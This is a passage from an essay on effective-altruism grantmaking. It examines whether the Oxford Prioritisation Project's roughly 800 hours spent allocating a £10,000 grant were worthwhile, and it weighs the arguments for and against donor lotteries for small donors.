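In 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities argues that donors who don't use an explicit model still rely on unstated assumptions, which nobody can check. With a model, they can at least see how much changing an assumption affects the recommendation.

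The new fund uses 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions, which it calls worldviews, whereas the Oxford team relied on one prior. Some of these worldviews also give less weight to very high estimates. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes one approach that does this for the top 2.5% of simulated results, and notes that this threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results. The fund considers only recipients with enough data to model. It does not yet cover alternative proteins or efforts to get more people working on important causes, so it could not have helped the Oxford students assess the Good Food Institute or 80,000 Hours.

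Readers have disputed its inputs too. One asked whether giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away would change the result dramatically. Rethink Priorities confirmed that it could, though using several worldviews reduces the problem. Another complained that the fund's online quiz for donors didn't let them value shrimp low enough. Apart from an option to ignore animals completely, the lowest setting valued a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's, while a comparison based on neuron counts would put it about a thousand times lower.

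A third reader worried that the researchers might be biased, since half the team seemed to have been strong advocates of animal welfare work and none seemed especially interested in global health. The reader based this partly on an AI model's ranking of the researchers' past work. Rethink Priorities replied that the people listed were not the project's main contributors. Its chief executive added that staff backgrounds are a very rough guide to bias, since an evaluator may hire specialists in a field because it has already found good opportunities there. Donors who still disagree can enter their own assumptions in the online tool, much as the Oxford team invited its readers to try a different prior.

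## Was the Project worth its cost, and what does it imply for small donors?

Even with perfect models, the Project would have directed only £10,000, and the work took a lot of time. Sittler estimated that he spent about 500 focused hours on it and at least 200 less focused ones, and Lagerros estimated that he spent 100. These add up to at least 800 hours, but Sittler timed only about 150 of his, so the total is mostly an estimate. It also leaves out the other seven members. If they averaged 50 hours each (an invented figure), the whole team spent at least 1,150 hours.

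Lagerros and Sittler thought the other costs were small. Dalton gave about 15 hours of advice and Cotton-Barratt fewer than five. They argued that CEA probably lost little by providing the grant, because the money was always likely to go to a strong charity, not one several times worse than what CEA would otherwise have funded.

### Should they have found jobs instead?

The Project's two leaders together worked 800 hours to grant £10,000, or £12.50 per hour. One LessWrong reader thought this made the exercise look "somewhat crazy", arguing that the leaders could have earned more than £10,000 in minimum-wage jobs and added it to the original sum. After someone questioned the arithmetic, the reader corrected the figure to about £6,000, based on the minimum wage of £7.50 an hour. But the reader thought both leaders could have found work at £12.50 an hour, which would have doubled the donation.

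A member of the team largely agreed, writing that the grant was too small for the effort and that there were better uses of the time than minimum-wage work. The member disagreed only with the reader's claim that the larger sum could have gone to almost any reasonably effective charity, citing the hundredfold spread in the estimates for the shortlist.

The spread in how much good charities do could matter a lot. Minimum-wage work would have raised the donation from £10,000 to £16,000, so research had to increase the good done by the grant by 60% to match it. Suppose research has some chance of moving the money to a better charity and otherwise changes nothing. If the new charity is 100 times as good as the old one, a chance of about 0.6% is enough. If it is twice as good, the chance has to be 60%. If it is only 50% better, research can't match the larger donation through the grant even if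 it always changes the choice.

The hundredfold spread supports the case for the Project only if it is real and the money would otherwise have gone somewhere much worse. Some of the spread must come from errors in very speculative models. The second condition is doubtful too, because CEA knew the field well. The leaders argued that the grant cost little because CEA would have found something nearly as good, but if so, the students had little room to improve on CEA's choice. They chose a charity that was already well known in EA, which doesn't suggest that they had found something CEA had missed.

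Spending 800 hours on the Project was probably a poor way to improve a £10,000 grant, so its defenders have to rely on its other goals.

### Sittler's verdict

Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that the Project did slightly more harm than good. Without it, he would have been happier and less stressed for more than six months, with more time for his studies. He planned to give a lot of weight to doing good when choosing a career, so he thought damage to his own progress could outweigh the Project's small benefits to others. He also believed he would have worked on prioritisation questions anyway and published something.

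He was slightly more confident that the Project was bad by his own values, which give more weight to his and his friends' well-being. He would probably choose not to live through it again. He would have preferred to build models informally with two or three close friends and revise them quickly, with or without money to give away, though he didn't know in January 2017 how good that option was.

On the other side, the two leaders, Lagerros and Sittler, guessed that between 25% and 75% of the value the Project created came from their becoming wiser and more experienced, especially Sittler, who had never led a team before. They admit that this wide range rests on intuitions they find hard to put into words. Even 25% is a large share for two people in a project meant to train nine and inform many more. Lagerros and Sittler would presumably learn less from a repeat, though new leaders might learn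 as much as they did.

Sittler said he would change his mind and consider the Project worthwhile if its lessons improved one of his major career decisions, if the member the Project had possibly influenced went into prioritisation research, or if another group copied the idea and got radically better results.

Several readers thought Sittler was judging the Project by the wrong standard. One wrote on the EA Forum that a project can be worth starting, given what people know at the time, even if it turns out badly. Plant compared it to "hits-based" charity, in which donors back ideas that will probably fail but would do a lot of good if they worked. He also thought the Project had probably been a good use of Sittler's time, since many people don't learn to manage a real team with a deadline until they are much older.

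The Project's leaders are right that one bad result doesn't show that the bet was bad. But a good bet needs reasonable odds as well as a large possible benefit, and the leaders concede that they misread some early evidence about training beginners. Most of the possible benefit was also in creating a model for other groups to copy, so it matters whether anyone used what the Project had learned.

### A week and £2,000

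Lagerros and Sittler think anyone who does repeat the Project should make it much shorter. They suggest either one month with periodic meetings and work sessions, or a week-long, full-time retreat. Less is lost if a short project fails, and a close deadline may motivate people. The leaders also noticed they had done their most important work, building the models and settling the inputs, in about that amount of time. A reader who liked the retreat idea pointed out that part-time volunteers waste hours remembering where they left off.

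The leaders say less about how a team of beginners would prepare for such a week without the months of study that came before the Oxford models.

The organisers also came to think that a grant of £1,000 to £2,000 might have achieved nearly all the benefits, because the money had so little effect on how the group reasoned. The larger sum may have attracted more and better applicants by showing that the organisers were serious, but they gave this little weight. They still considered £10,000 worth asking for, since they thought the true cost of the grant was low. They advised organisers of similar projects to tell the funder frankly that the size makes little difference, and to consider going ahead with less.

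A smaller grant makes the hourly figure harder to improve. Four people who each work 40 hours at a retreat spend 160 hours in total, which works out to £62.50 an hour for a £10,000 grant but £12.50 again for a £2,000 one. The retreat still compares favourably, because the original £12.50 left out most of the team, but a £2,000 project would have to be justified almost entirely by what people learned from it.

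People on and off the team disagreed about how large the grant should be. Those most involved tended to think a small grant would do, while outsiders tended to want a larger one. There was somewhat more agreement about £5,000. One reader on the EA Forum had considered joining but thought £10,000 was "too small to bother with", and said the Project would have needed far more money to seem serious. The messaging had also made it sound like a learning exercise for students. The reader now regretted staying away, and thought this reaction supported the leaders, since any ordinary sum would have had much the same effect.

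Lagerros and Sittler could see how the money affected people who joined the Project, but not who had ignored it because the sum was too small. They had no way to find out whether a grant of £100,000 would have drawn in experienced people.

Plant's proposal to exclude charities already favoured in EA would address a different weakness. If a team can fall back on a respected charity, even good research may not improve the grant. Plant thought a ban would also let members question received wisdom without looking stupid for choosing something unusual. But it could force them to reject the best charity they had found. That risk is easier to accept with £1,000 than with £10,000, so the proposal suits a small training project better than one whose main aim is to make a good grant.

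### Did anyone use the lessons?

Few people seem to have cited the review since 2017. The most interesting reference came in June 2021, when managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund answered questions on the EA Forum. The fund, one of the EA Funds, pools donations for projects that help the movement, and appointed managers choose the grants. Someone asked whether the fund had considered giving small sums to people who wanted to try grantmaking. The manager who replied was sceptical about giving any one person full control of the money, because group discussion and voting had stopped several harmful grants. But the manager suggested trying the idea with teams, like the Oxford Prioritisation Project, and was interested in funding one if somebody applied.

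This verdict is more positive than Sittler's, but group discussion would help a new team only if its members were more willing than the Oxford students to challenge each other and their director.

The other known references to the review are less substantial. In August 2021, someone planning a survey on why people switch causes put it on a short reading list about how to define a cause. A May 2022 comment on *Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 2022) also cites it. Hawking argues that some student groups drive away great people by trying to engage as many newcomers as possible, in ways that harm careful thinking. The Oxford leaders had made a related observation, that a demanding project attracted talented people whom the usual events had not.

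None of this is the successful copy that Sittler hoped for. The fund offered to consider an application, which suggests that the lack of a willing funder was not the main obstacle.

Professional grantmakers also work much faster. One of the fund's managers later estimated that it spent roughly one hour for every $10,000 it granted, which had made the manager uneasy at first but came to seem reasonable. The Oxford leaders spent 800 hours on a similar sum. Experience explains some of the difference, as does the fund's practice of waiting for applications instead of searching among all charities, but no plausible student project could make up a difference that large.

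At the same question session, a donor asked what to do with $1,000. The off-the-cuff answer was to give it directly to an organisation the donor was unusually well placed to judge, if there was one, and otherwise to enter a donor lottery.

### How a donor lottery works

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money, and one of them, drawn at random with odds proportional to their contribution, chooses where all of it goes. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for donor lotteries in 2016. He described a donor, Alice, with $1,000 to give. The time she would need for hundreds of hours of research is worth more than her donation. So she exchanges the $1,000 for a 1/100 chance to allocate $100,000, and does the research only if she wins.

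On average, Alice still directs $1,000, but her expected research costs fall by 99%. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 hours of research would let her do 20% more good with each dollar:

| Alice's plan | Average hours of research | Average good done, where an unresearched dollar counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give $1,000 now | 0 | 1,000 |
| Research, then give $1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Enter the lottery and research if she wins | 1 | 1,200 |
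| Enter the lottery and never research | 0 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that the last dollar of a $100,000 grant does as much good as the first. A small charity may not be able to use that much at once, and in that case Alice should prefer to give her $1,000 for certain. Other projects need a minimum sum, such as a year's salary for a new employee, and a small donor can fund them only by winning. Shulman suggested that small donors aim for pools of roughly $50,000 to $500,000. Above that range, he expected large donors to start missing good small opportunities.

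The first draw took place on 15 January 2017, the month the Project started. Eighteen people, including Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah from the Berkeley group, had each put in between $100 and $5,050, for a total of about $45,600. Paul Christiano held the money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities. A US government source of random numbers determined the winner, who had paid in $5,050 for an 11% chance and could then gamble again to try to reach $100,000.

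### Do winners make better decisions?

The winner of a donor lottery may not do the extra work. Kaufman (2022), in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, reports that when he was earning to give, he had enough money to justify serious research but did little. What he did didn't change his views, and he gave to the same places he would have chosen with much less money.

Kaufman's main objection was that entering a lottery makes it harder to talk with friends about giving. If a friend asks where you gave this year, "I entered a lottery and lost" is a confusing answer, and many people won't listen to the explanation. It also doesn't help a friend who wants to know where to donate. Kaufman thought this drawback outweighed the gain from better research, particularly because many more people were working full-time on allocating EA money than in 2016. Someone who can find better charities could also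 publish the research and influence other donors without winning a lottery.

Christiano replied that donors could give about 10% directly, so that they still had a best guess to talk about. He agreed that some lottery winners gave to the same kinds of things as before, but in the two cases he knew most about, winning had led to very different grants. He also thought most small donors gave much less effectively than Kaufman, so research could help them more. Another commenter had tried Kaufman's alternative of publishing research, but it moved less money than hoped and made the commenter more eager to enter a lottery.

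Lorenzo Buonanno, who had won a $500,000 lottery, gave a more detailed account and warned that he was extremely biased. The sum was large enough to justify asking knowledgeable people whether particular funds were reliable. He concluded that one popular fund probably had not been reliable, and said he might otherwise have given to it. He learned basic ideas such as population ethics only after winning. His account is better evidence that he learned than that he made good grants, but it shows that a large sum changed at least one person's behaviour.

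*Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2025) argues that a randomly chosen lottery winner is unlikely to beat EA Funds after a 40-hour week of work, because EA Funds picks managers for their skill and keeps them long enough to improve. A few months of work might be enough, but that means about 500 hours for a grant of perhaps $100,000 to $200,000, or $200 to $400 granted per hour. That is far more than the Oxford leaders' £12.50 per hour, but it is still a heavy use of time if the winner does only slightly better than a fund. Other donors also could not learn much from the results, since the last published write-up came from the 2018–2019 lottery.

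Neel Nanda answered that the case for lotteries doesn't require winners to make better grants than anyone else. If he would put the same effort into giving away either sum, a 10% chance of ten times as much money does the same expected good for a tenth of the expected effort. If he won, he could still give the money to a fund. AnonymousEAForumAccount accepted that this option has some value but worried that winners would overrate their own judgement, and saw no evidence that any had deferred to EA Funds.

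Nanda's argument for lotteries seems sound for a donor who would otherwise spend many hours choosing where to give. A lottery offers almost nothing to someone who would give to GiveWell or a fund in five minutes, because there is almost no effort to save. The stronger claim, that lotteries make donations much better, depends on what winners do, and winners have published too little to settle it.

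### Would a lottery have suited the Project?

Kaufman's and AnonymousEAForumAccount's arguments apply fairly directly to the Project, though neither discusses it. With CEA's permission, the students could have exchanged their £10,000 for a 10% chance to allocate £100,000. If they had won, they would have allocated £125 for each of the leaders' 800 hours. If they had lost, they could have gone back to their studies, which Sittler might have preferred.

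A lottery would have been a bad way to train nine people, though, because nine times out of ten there would have been no grant to research, no models to build and nothing to publish. One critic of lotteries made a similar point about the wider community, arguing that the winner may think harder about giving, but everyone else has less reason to think about it at all. Shulman had already suggested in 2016 that donors keep back a smaller sum for practice, and accepted that if practice mattered enough, it could be a reason to avoid lotteries entirely.

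A group that wants both could split the money. It might spend a week deciding where to give £1,000, an amount within the range that Lagerros and Sittler thought would have been enough, and put the other £9,000 into a lottery for a 9% chance at £100,000. Members would get practice whether or not they won. If they did win, they would already have some idea whether they were good at choosing grants, and could pass the money to a professional fund if they weren't.
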